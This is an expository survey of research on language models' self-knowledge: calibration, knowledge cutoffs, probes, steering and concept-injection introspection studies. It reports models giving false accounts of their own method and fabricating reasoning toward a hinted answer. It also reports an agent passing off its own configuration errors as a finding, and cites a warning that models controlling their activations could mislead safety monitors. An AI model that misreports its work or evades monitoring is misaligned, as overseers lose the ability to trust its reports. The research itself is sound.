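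In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these precautions on 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026. The facts were economic statistics, share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. For each fact, a model had to pick the right value from a short list. In a separate prompt, it picked both a value and a statement that it knew the value or was guessing. The accuracy figures exclude numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and they weight rate rises, cuts and months without change equally. Guessing would score about 27%.

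GPT-5 answered 76% of these questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it claimed not to know. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then offered the correct figure, 55.51, as a guess.

Part of this gap could come from the format, since someone may recognise a share price among four options without being able to recall it. Lucky guessing explains little of the gap, because on facts GPT-5 said it did not know, its accuracy was 75% for the period its knowledge covers and 33% for later facts.

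GPT-5 identified its knowledge cutoff much more accurately. The facts it claimed to know ran up to the third quarter of 2024, which is when its knowledge ended and is also OpenAI's stated cutoff. Identifying the cutoff accounts for some of its apparent skill at separating known from unknown facts. Its accuracy was 34 points higher on facts it claimed to know than on facts it disclaimed, but the gap was only 18 points when the researchers compared facts from the same period. So GPT-5 seems to identify its cutoff well but to be less reliable about which earlier facts it has learned.

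Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, erred in a more dangerous direction. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed knowledge of the next seven quarters. Meta's stated cutoff is even later, December 2023, but it describes the training text, not what the model retained from it. An assistant that relied on that date could trust its memory for two and a half years too long. These boundaries depend partly on the threshold used to define them. With a looser threshold, Llama's gap between claimed and actual knowledge stays at six or seven quarters, while the gap for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, grows from one quarter to six.

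The models' claims also changed easily without any change in knowledge. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were a date before the event, the share of answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy went from 76% to 75%.

The facts in this benchmark, such as the inflation rate in June 2023, do not change over time. In the dosing error, by contrast, the assistant presents an answer that used to be right as if it were current. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) studies such errors by comparing a model's answer about who holds a post with a dated list of the people who have held it. A model that names a former holder may be accurately recalling who held the post at the end of its training. Even a system that knew its exact cutoff would also need to know that posts change hands to recognize that its answer might be outdated.

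The strongest model Qian and colleagues tested was GPT-5, released in 2025. They report no results for the later GPT-6 and Claude Fable models.

### Questions that the system cannot answer as posed

Suppose a doctor asks the dosing assistant for a child's dose of a drug but does not give the child's weight, which the dose depends on. Nobody could answer correctly without the weight, but the assistant can produce a plausible number by assuming an average child. It should ask for the weight instead. In a second case, the doctor offers four doses to choose from and all are wrong, so the assistant should reject all four. In a third, the question is complete but the assistant has never learned the answer, so it should consult a reference.

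To choose correctly, a system would have to represent what information this type of question requires, and its own tendency to answer even when that information is missing. Ordinary multiple-choice exams encourage that tendency, because one option is always right and choosing the least implausible one is a good strategy.

The usual way of computing confidence can also hide the problem. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.02 to one of four listed doses and 0.001 to each of the other three, with nearly all the rest going to answers outside the list. An evaluator who rescales the four probabilities to add up to 1 will record 87% confidence in the first dose. That figure is correct only if we assume that one of the four is right.

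MetaMedQA is a benchmark of 1,373 medical questions that tests for these failures. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, used it on models of a kind that reach expert-level accuracy in medical exams. The models had significant gaps in recognising the limits of their knowledge, and had trouble adjusting their confidence and identifying questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. One measure, how often a model chose "None of the above" when that was correct, rests on 115 questions. Each model's score on it has a margin of error of up to nine points in either direction, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

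Griot and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as Qwen2 7b. A reanalysis, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), ran the benchmark on two OpenAI models, the small gpt-4.1-nano and the much newer gpt-5.5. It objects to treating metacognition as a single ability. A model might detect that the right option is missing but fail to detect that the answer is unknown, and its skill at either might not match how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The objection is sensible because the three cases above call for different knowledge. A better confidence score in a newer model would therefore not show that the model had stopped answering incomplete questions.

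### A false account of one's own method

The first thing a self-model has to cover is how the system reached its answer, which a model can get wrong even when the answer is right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two computations that Claude 3.5 Haiku runs in parallel when it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One estimates the size of the sum, the other works out its last digit, and the model combines them to get 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1.

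Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had no such guidance for doing sums in a single step and developed its own methods.

The mismatch matters because the two methods would fail on different sums. A typical mistake in the school method is forgetting to carry the 1, which makes the answer ten too low. This can only happen when the last digits add up to ten or more. With the parallel method, a poor estimate could lead to a wrong answer on any sum. For example, 32 + 54 needs no carrying, but if the system correctly found that the last digit is 6 and estimated the total at about 92, it would choose 96 over the correct 86, because 96 is closer to the estimate. This example is hypothetical, but it shows that a system that believed its own explanation could look for errors in the wrong sums and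 try to prevent them by checking its carrying.

In a more worrying case from the same study, the model had to find the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. It sometimes claimed to have done the calculation, though the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce intermediate steps that led to it.

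Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even for short prompts, so a calculation may have taken place even if the method shows no trace of it. But the finding that models do not add the way schoolchildren do has independent support. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices.

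A self-model could be useful without a map of such circuits. It could record the sums the system gets wrong, and note that the system's explanations of mental arithmetic come from human writing and are weak evidence of how reliable its arithmetic is. Neither study covers a current frontier model. Newer models also write out much more of their reasoning, and a model that carries the 1 in writing may describe its method correctly.

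### Confidence that rises during an argument

A system's confidence can also go wrong as a conversation goes on. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions in pairs. Each debate had three rounds, and after writing each speech a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. They ran 60 debates between different models and three more sets of 60 in which each model faced a copy of itself. In one of these three sets, they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they showed both sides the bets.

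| Setting | Average first bet | Average last bet | Debates with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, bets made public | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Prasad and Nguyen identify five failures in these results. The models were overconfident before they had seen any opposing argument, and their confidence then rose as the debate went on. In most debates between different models, both sides ended up highly confident of winning. Confidence also rose against an identical opponent, even when the models knew they had a 50% chance of winning. The notes in which a model explained its bet sometimes gave a different probability from the bet. Where the notes contained a number, the mismatch rate was 9% in debates between different models and 20%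 when bets were public.

Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have more than a 75% chance of winning. They are right about the chances themselves, but two debaters with different information could each have reason to be confident, and neither debater in this experiment had seen the other's latest speech when it placed its bet. The average bets are harder to justify. Each debate has one winner and one loser, so calibrated bets must average 50%, whoever the judges are. This matters because the AI judges often disagreed with one another, and the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time.

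The upward drift is an error for a similar reason. New evidence can raise a debater's confidence or lower it, but a well-calibrated debater cannot expect in advance that it will go up. If $p_t$ is the probability after round $t$, then the expected value of the next one, given everything known so far, must be the same:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}\mid \text{information at round } t]=p_t.$$

A debater who could foresee a ten-point rise in its bet should have either made the higher bet at the start or ignored the rise as an effect of arguing. With even odds, it clearly should have ignored the rise.

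To do this, a system would have to represent that arguing for an assigned side inflates its confidence. Subtracting 33 points from its confidence everywhere would fix the average final bet in debates between different models but make it badly underconfident on ordinary factual questions. The subtraction could even be wrong in other kinds of argument. Prasad and Nguyen cite research by Xu and colleagues in which persuasive conversation led models to abandon correct beliefs. An assistant that argues with a pharmacist about a dose might therefore become too sure of itself or give in too easily, and it would need to know which it tends to do in that situation.

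When the researchers asked each model to consider why its opponent might win, average confidence rose less, from 67% to only 70%, but the models were still overconfident at the start. Some of the confidence may also have been part of the role, since the prompts told each model to argue for a side and to think of its bets as amounts of money. The models, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

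### Favouring one's own work and first attempts

Evidence on how the newest models judge their own output comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

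*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set too low a limit on how much text they could generate, and 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

To avoid this, Astra would have had to consider its own set-up as a possible cause of a surprising result. It could then have checked whether the failed runs had reached the limit and repeated them with a higher limit. Even a well-calibrated confidence of 60% in its conclusion would not have shown that the limit might be the cause.

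A self-model also has to cover the model's tendency to rate its own output too generously when comparing it with others' work. One plausible cause is that the same weights write the work and assess it, so the model is likely to miss the same flaws in review that it missed while writing. If so, asking a model to review its own draft has some of the weakness of resampling, and a second opinion from a copy of the same model adds little.

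*Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a related result from Epoch. Owen and Bye asked agents to discover a new training technique that would match one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, although the agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. An agent that accepts its first workable idea as a success has little reason to spend the rest of its budget looking for a better one.

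All three tests come from one organisation, so they show that these tendencies exist in recent models but are weaker evidence of how common the tendencies are in other work.

### Lost competence that confidence does not register

Suppose the hospital runs the dosing assistant on its own computers. To make it fit, an engineer quantizes the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits of precision. The assistant now gets more doses wrong. If it was well calibrated before, one might expect its confidence to fall along with its accuracy.

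*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this expectation. It compared several ways a model can be less capable: being smaller, losing part of its memory, having its reasoning cut short, and being quantized. It also examined models that answer from supplied evidence. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration and overconfidence, depending on where their competence came from. In some narrow ranges of damage, which the study calls overconfident failure bands, a model lost a substantial part of its ability but remained highly confident.

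A hypothetical case shows why a narrow band could be dangerous. A hospital's assistant is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on average. After moderate damage, it is right 65% of the time but still reports 88%. After severe damage, it is right 20% of the time and reports 30%. If the hospital monitored average confidence, it would notice the severe damage, but the moderately damaged assistant would still look fit for use.

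The study also found that partial or stale memory produces much stronger overconfidence than complete ignorance. This fits the dosing case, where an assistant that remembers an old dose has a definite, familiar answer to give, whereas it would have none for a drug it had never come across. One possible mechanism is the circuit that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a merely familiar name can suppress the response "I don't know".

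Here the system would have to represent its own present condition. Training cannot fully provide that, because a model that learned its reliability during training would have learned about the undamaged version. The harness is a better place for this information. It can record that an engineer has compressed the weights or that a time limit has cut the reasoning short, and it can store the system's results on a standard set of test questions from before and after the change.

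### What could reveal each kind of error

The six kinds of error differ in where a warning could come from. For some, the conversation contains a clue, while others show up only in the model's internal activity or when somebody checks its work.

| Kind of error | Clue in the input | Internal signal | What outside feedback adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated knowledge | Today's date and the type of fact | Possibly, through a probe | Which facts have changed |
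| Unanswerable question | A missing fact or a missing right option | Signs that the model lacks the answer | How often the system answers anyway |
| False account of method | None | Yes, for researchers who trace the computation | Which problems the system gets wrong |
| Confidence rising in argument | The system has been defending a side | Its own earlier, lower bets | How large the correction should be |
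| Favouring own work | The system wrote one of the candidates | None that these studies identify | Grades from people who do not know the author |
| Lost competence | None, unless the harness reports the change | Unreliable, since confidence can stay high | Accuracy on graded questions |

A system needs the least outside help to detect incomplete questions. If the child's weight is missing, the omission is visible in the text, and a rule that lists the required information could catch it before the model answers. Errors that arise when the system argues for a position need the next least help to detect, because the transcript shows that it has been defending one, and the harness can keep its first bet to compare with its last.

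Internal signals are of more limited use for detecting outdated facts. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge* trains probes to recognise expired answers from a model's activations, and reports that the results are inflated unless the test covers only years after the model's cutoff. It also examines whether such a probe detects that an answer has expired or only that the model has retrieved an earlier officeholder. No probe could detect news that never reached the weights. At best, it could detect signs that a fact is of a kind that tends to change, which would be a reason to look it up.

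Researchers found all six kinds of error by checking models against something other than the models' own judgement, such as dated records, an answer key, a trace of the computation or the fact that only one side can win. A system therefore needs outside feedback to learn that a condition leads to errors, even if it can then recognise the condition unaided. For self-preference and lost competence, it needs that feedback repeatedly. A system that knows it overrates its own drafts still cannot tell which draft is better, and a system whose weights have been compressed cannot use earlier test results to tell how many doses it now gets wrong.

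## Internal signs of knowing, and whether a model can read them

Some systematic errors leave traces inside a model that do not appear in its answers. Researchers with access to the network can look for these traces, but a self-model requires the system itself to use them. There is much stronger evidence that researchers can read such traces than that models can.

### Reading activations from outside

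As a network processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for every token, and each layer adds its own results to that list. A probe takes the list at one layer, written as a vector $h$, and turns it into a probability that some property is present:

$$P(\text{property}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b).$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the list, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers find the weights using examples where they already know whether the property is present, such as activations from a thousand quiz answers marked right or wrong. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the higher the probe's probability.

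Probes can detect signs of error that a model doesn't put into words. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion weights stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Their stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, but probes on the same questions reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

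A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A mechanic can measure the temperature of an engine even if the car has no gauge on its dashboard. To test for use, researchers change the activations and watch what happens. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction while the model runs,

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\hat{w},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In ablation, they remove whatever lies along the direction. If steering changes the model's behaviour, the direction can influence that behaviour. If ablation changes it, the model was relying on the direction.

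*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, presented at ICML in 2026, applied both tests to signals of uncertainty. The researchers looked for directions that track how uncertain the model is between the options of a factual multiple-choice question. These directions carried over to other datasets, to the model's stated confidence and to its decisions to delegate a question. Steering along them changed how readily the model delegated. Ablating them had weaker and more selective effects, so the model probably has other routes to the same decisions. The results are still fairly good evidence that the model uses one internal signal of uncertainty for several purposes, rather than a separate learned habit for each kind of prompt.

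The researchers defined this signal by the probabilities the model gives to its answers, so, like other measures of output consistency, it would probably miss a superseded dose.

### A default that familiar names switch off

Another signal indicates whether the model has anything stored about a subject. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found a circuit that produces a "can't answer" response by default. When a question names someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress the default and the model answers. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers have matched to a concept. For the unknown name Michael Batkin, the default stays on and the model declines. When the researchers switched on the known-name features for the Batkin question, the model answered that he plays chess.

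In *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, Ferrando (2024) describes similar features that indicate whether a model recognises something, such as an athlete or a film. Steering with these features could make a model refuse questions about things it did recognise, so they affect its behaviour as well as being detectable by a probe.

The circuit fails when the model recognizes a name but knows little else about the person. The default switches off anyway, and the model makes something up. The circuit also would not catch an outdated dose, because it does not depend on whether a stored answer is still current.

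### Six states, or six wordings

Li and colleagues make a broader claim about what researchers can read from activations. They propose that models have six "functional metacognitive states", and they induce each one by putting one of two opposite framings before the same question.

| State | One framing | Opposite framing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The answer will receive a score | A friend is asking casually |
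| Self-assessed capability | The model is an expert | The model is small and often wrong |
| Perceived risk | Errors have consequences | Nothing is at stake |
| Computational effort | Answer immediately | Take time and show all reasoning |
| Audience expertise | Explain to a researcher | Explain to a small child |
| Intentionality | Give only a precise fact | Explore the topic freely |

For each state, Li and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of prompts and trained probes to tell the two framings apart. The probes averaged 63% accuracy in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, 85% in one with 14 billion, and about 100% in the two largest. They then steered models along the probes' directions. Steering for effort made a 30-billion-weight model's answers 28% shorter and raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 81% to 88%. Steering for capability raised the 14-billion-weight model's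 accuracy from 25% to 44%. Steering for audience expertise alone did almost nothing, even in models where probes detected it almost perfectly, so the models seem to represent this information without using it much.

A simpler explanation for the probes' success is that they recognise the wording of the prompt. In the 30-billion-weight model, the effort probe was already perfect after the first layer, when the network has done little more than encode the words. Li and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts by applying the probes to questions from an unrelated benchmark, where accuracy averaged 81% across the Qwen models. But they kept the same framing templates, so a probe that had only learned to recognise those sentences could also have scored well. The probes would have to work on new wordings, or on prompts with no framing, before it made sense to call these states self-monitoring.

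The steering results are harder to dismiss, although their 25% starting point is strangely low for a benchmark that Li and colleagues describe as nearly saturated by leading models. If casting a model as incompetent really does make it less accurate, a self-model should include this among the conditions that make errors more likely. The harness could check the prompt for that framing.

### Where spoken confidence comes from

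None of this explains what happens inside a model when someone asks how confident it is. The model might compute a number when asked, by looking back at the question and its answer, or it might have already assessed the answer on finishing it and only retrieve the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two possibilities, mainly on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B.

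The researchers focused on the line break straight after the answer. A language model's activations can depend on earlier text but not on later text, so an assessment at the line break cannot be a response to a later request for one. Steering the activations there raised or lowered the confidence that the model later stated, while steering one token further on had no effect. In another experiment, they copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence answer. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in that run were unchanged. Finally, they prevented the model from using the question and answer directly when it produced its rating, and this disturbed the rating no more than a control did.

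These results all suggest retrieval. Gemma appears to form a separate evaluation of its answer automatically, whereas Steyvers and Peters thought that language models might not do so unless prompted. The evaluation draws on more than token probabilities. Activations at the line break accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for a combination of six measures of token probability. But stated confidence was slightly worse than token probability at predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

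In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers to about 7,200 quiz questions and asked whether each was correct. The model marked 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones (about 1,200). When it could then answer again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Token probability did not predict which wrong answers the model would flag. A probe at the line break did, with an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.72 for the best combination of measures such as stated confidence and token probability. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model's internal evaluation holds more information about its accuracy than the model expresses. This slightly overstates the result, because the probe predicted the model's own verdict, not whether the answer was right. For the 1,200 errors that the model endorsed,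 the activations at the line break mostly indicated approval. These activations also weakly predicted which flagged or revised errors the model could fix, with an AUROC of 0.61 for successful revisions.

The signal guides some behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma abstained more often when its confidence was low, but when it was given no threshold, it still answered unless its confidence was below about 39%.

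Other parts of a network can distort the number before the model reports it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with 3 billion weights. They selected questions on which a model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right answer when they substituted it. They traced the excess confidence to a small set of components in the middle and late layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the activity of ten of these components with an average value reduced expected calibration error on the quiz dataset PopQA from 0.570 to 0.018.

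The change may have improved calibration by making the model more like Reporter A. Its Brier score afterward was 0.161, about the same as it would get by always reporting 20% confidence if it answered 20% of the questions correctly. A gentler intervention left a larger calibration error, 0.063, but achieved a better Brier score, 0.146, so the change that produced near-perfect calibration probably also reduced the model's discrimination somewhat.

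### Neurofeedback

In Gemma, then, one part of the network produces an evaluation and another part reads it, but this channel carries only one kind of signal. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can learn to report any feature of its activations an experimenter chooses.

Their method comes from neuroscience. In a neurofeedback experiment, a person who fears spiders might look at pictures of them while a scanner turns their brain activity into a fear score. The person sees the score and tries to lower it by whatever mental strategy works.

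For the language model version, Ji-An and colleagues used short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral acts. They chose a direction $w$ in the model's activations, averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence to get $\bar{h}$, and gave the sentence a label according to where it fell along that direction:

$$\text{label}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w\cdot\bar{h}>t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

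The threshold $t$ splits the sentences into two groups. The experimenters showed the model up to a few hundred labelled sentences without telling it what the labels meant. In the reporting task, the model had to label a new sentence. In explicit control, it had to write a sentence whose activations would get a given label. In implicit control, the experimenters supplied the sentence, and the model had to shift its activations towards the label.

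Llama-3.1-8B improved at reporting as it saw more examples. It did best on a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. It did worse on principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and its performance declined further down the ranking. Even at its best, the model was well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Control followed a similar pattern, and implicit control was much weaker than explicit control. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small "metacognitive space" within their activations. They also warn that a model with such control could mislead a safety monitor that probes activations.

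### Privileged access

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the reporting task requires a model to monitor anything. A model can tell that "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" describes something wrong by reading the sentence. If the labels follow morality, the model can succeed by learning to sort sentences that way, as it would learn any other classification from examples.

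They therefore require privileged access, meaning that a correct report must depend on internal states and not only on cues in the input. Without outside interference, a network's input fully determines its activations, so an observer with a copy of the network could compute them all. The practical test is whether a much simpler observer does just as well. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the network's initial representations of the words, before any layer had combined them. For labels based on principal components, these classifiers matched or beat the full model.

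They also replaced the morality direction with an arbitrary one by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The new direction was just as real a feature of the activations, so a model with general access to its activations could still have reported it. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. The "metacognitive space" may therefore consist of what a reader could infer from the sentences.

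The same problem affected a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that is more relevant to self-models. A model had to predict how strongly its stored knowledge would hold up against a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. Classifiers that saw only two of the names involved did at least as well. Singh and colleagues suspect that these classifiers used something as simple as how common the names are. A ward could still use such a cue, but an outside program could supply it equally well.

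Their objection also applies to explicit control, since a model that can write a moral sentence on request will produce the matching activations. The objection is less convincing for implicit control, where the model did not choose the words. But the effects of implicit control were small, and any instruction in the prompt is likely to change the activations that follow it.

### Injected concepts

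To establish privileged access, an experimenter can change something inside the model that leaves no trace in the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this using concept injection. For each of 50 words, Lindsey asked a Claude model to "Tell me about" the word, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for that concept. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector to the activations while the model processed the question and replied.

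Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes. That influence must be internal, so that the model is not just reading its own earlier output. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, not just output the injected word. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence for this last criterion.

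At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept before mentioning it, and then named it, in about 20% of trials. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes, so a general bias towards agreement does not explain the result.

Failures were far more common than successes. In one failure, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection.

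In a related experiment with a more natural task, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response as if the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to. The model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether an output was its own.

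Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how detection works in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. They found a two-stage circuit in which features called gates produce the answer "no" by default. A very large number of other features, called evidence carriers, each respond to changes in a particular direction and together suppress the gates. When the researchers held the gates at their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The circuit resembles the known-name circuit, in which other signals also have to switch off a default response.

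How often a model reports an injection depends heavily on its later training.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | 40–42% | 42.3% |
| Standard assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The pretrained version reported injections just as often when there were none, so its reports don't indicate whether an injection occurred, even though it may look better than the standard assistant. In another model family, the ability to detect injections first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies; training it to imitate good replies was not enough. Training can also teach a model to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues ablated the direction responsible for refusals, detection rose by 53 percentage points, although the model correctly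 named the concept in only 24% of trials. A small trained addition to the activations raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms.

A push towards "yes" cannot be the whole reason a model reports detecting an injected concept, although other researchers had worried that it was. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, and steered from one to the other, then in the opposite direction. Both directions triggered detection in 23% of these pairs. If steering one way only pushed the model towards "yes", steering the opposite way should have pushed it towards "no".

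### Tampering, or just something odd

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets their first condition, privileged access. Their second condition, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal state was altered". They contrast this with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could be very accurate without representing anything about the system's states.

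They also point out that in Lindsey's design, something is unusual on every trial with an injection. To separate detecting an injection from noticing something unusual, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but its activations are unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false alarms and a fair rate of detection, but they also frequently reported an injection on gaslight trials. When Singh and colleagues offered a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen tended to report that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B failed this version too.

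Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspective access if the change is internal and the model's report depends on that change without merely translating it into words. They also designed a harder task, in which they inject a concept at one of ten labelled tokens in the prompt, or at none, and the model must give the right label or answer "none". They score only the first token of the reply, so the model cannot use its own output as a clue.

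Average accuracy was 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Putting the concept's name in the text, with no injection, did not produce accurate reports of its position. This is some evidence against the idea that any oddity is enough to produce such reports, although a stray word is a much milder disturbance than a prompt built around an obsession. Zou and colleagues also found that one group of components affects whether the model reports a change and another helps select the position. When they combined activity from two different injections, the answer usually matched the injection that supplied the second group's activity.

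The accuracy figures are inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary tests. False alarms could also be very common. When the digits were shuffled, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none.

Part of this dispute is about the word "introspection". Singh and colleagues say that Lindsey defines the target functionally, and they object to the stronger reading that the word suggests. On a functional definition, a threshold that reliably responds to tampering could count as monitoring. The gaslight result matters even on that definition, because a system that cannot tell altered activations from a strange prompt cannot indicate which remedy is needed. If someone has altered the assistant's activations, the hospital should take it out of service, but if a nurse has pasted in a strange prompt, deleting the prompt is enough.

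### Why an anomaly detector would miss the old dose

The circuit that Macar and colleagues describe responds to departures from the model's usual processing, such as an injected concept. A systematic error is part of that usual processing. When the assistant recalls a superseded dose, its processing is the same as when the dose was correct, so there is no anomaly to detect. An assistant could therefore notice and name every injected concept without being able to identify which of its doses are out of date, or keep an accurate list of the drug classes it gets wrong without ever detecting an injection.

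Concept injection shows that a model's report can depend on an internal state that the text does not reveal. A self-model could use such a channel for its first part, which covers how an answer came about. The "bread" experiment suggests that models can make some use of their earlier activations when judging where an output came from.

A more relevant experiment than naming injected words would put the current guideline in the prompt, block the model from using it while generating the dose, and then ask the model where the dose came from. If the model judged only by the text, it would name the guideline, because the guideline is in the prompt. A model that could monitor its own recall would answer that the dose came from memory and that someone should check it.

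## Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A model might use its internal signs of uncertainty better if training rewarded it for doing so, which ordinary training mostly does not do.

### Why guessing pays

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

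"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces confident false answers to both pretraining and post-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them in pretraining, and a date that appears once is hard to memorise. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual grading discourages this. A right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore scores $p$ points on average, which beats declining however small $p$ is. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score it below a fair answer that contains invented facts.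 Developers who tune their models to do well on these benchmarks will favour models that guess when they are unsure.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p>t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

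This removes the reward for guessing, but the model still has to estimate $p$. A dosing assistant that puts 97% of its probability on a superseded dose, and treats that as its chance of being right, would still answer with that dose at a threshold of 0.9 and lose nine points every time. With enough of these losses in training, it might learn to withhold the answer, but it is unclear what it would have learned about itself.

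### Predicting "I know this"

A more direct approach is to grade a model's answers and train the model to predict the grades. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* with models including one with 52 billion weights. They called the predicted quantity P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They regarded it as a question about the model itself, because different models know different things. They estimated the true value for each question by grading many of the model's attempts to answer it. If a model got a question right in seven attempts out of ten, for example, the target would be about 70%.

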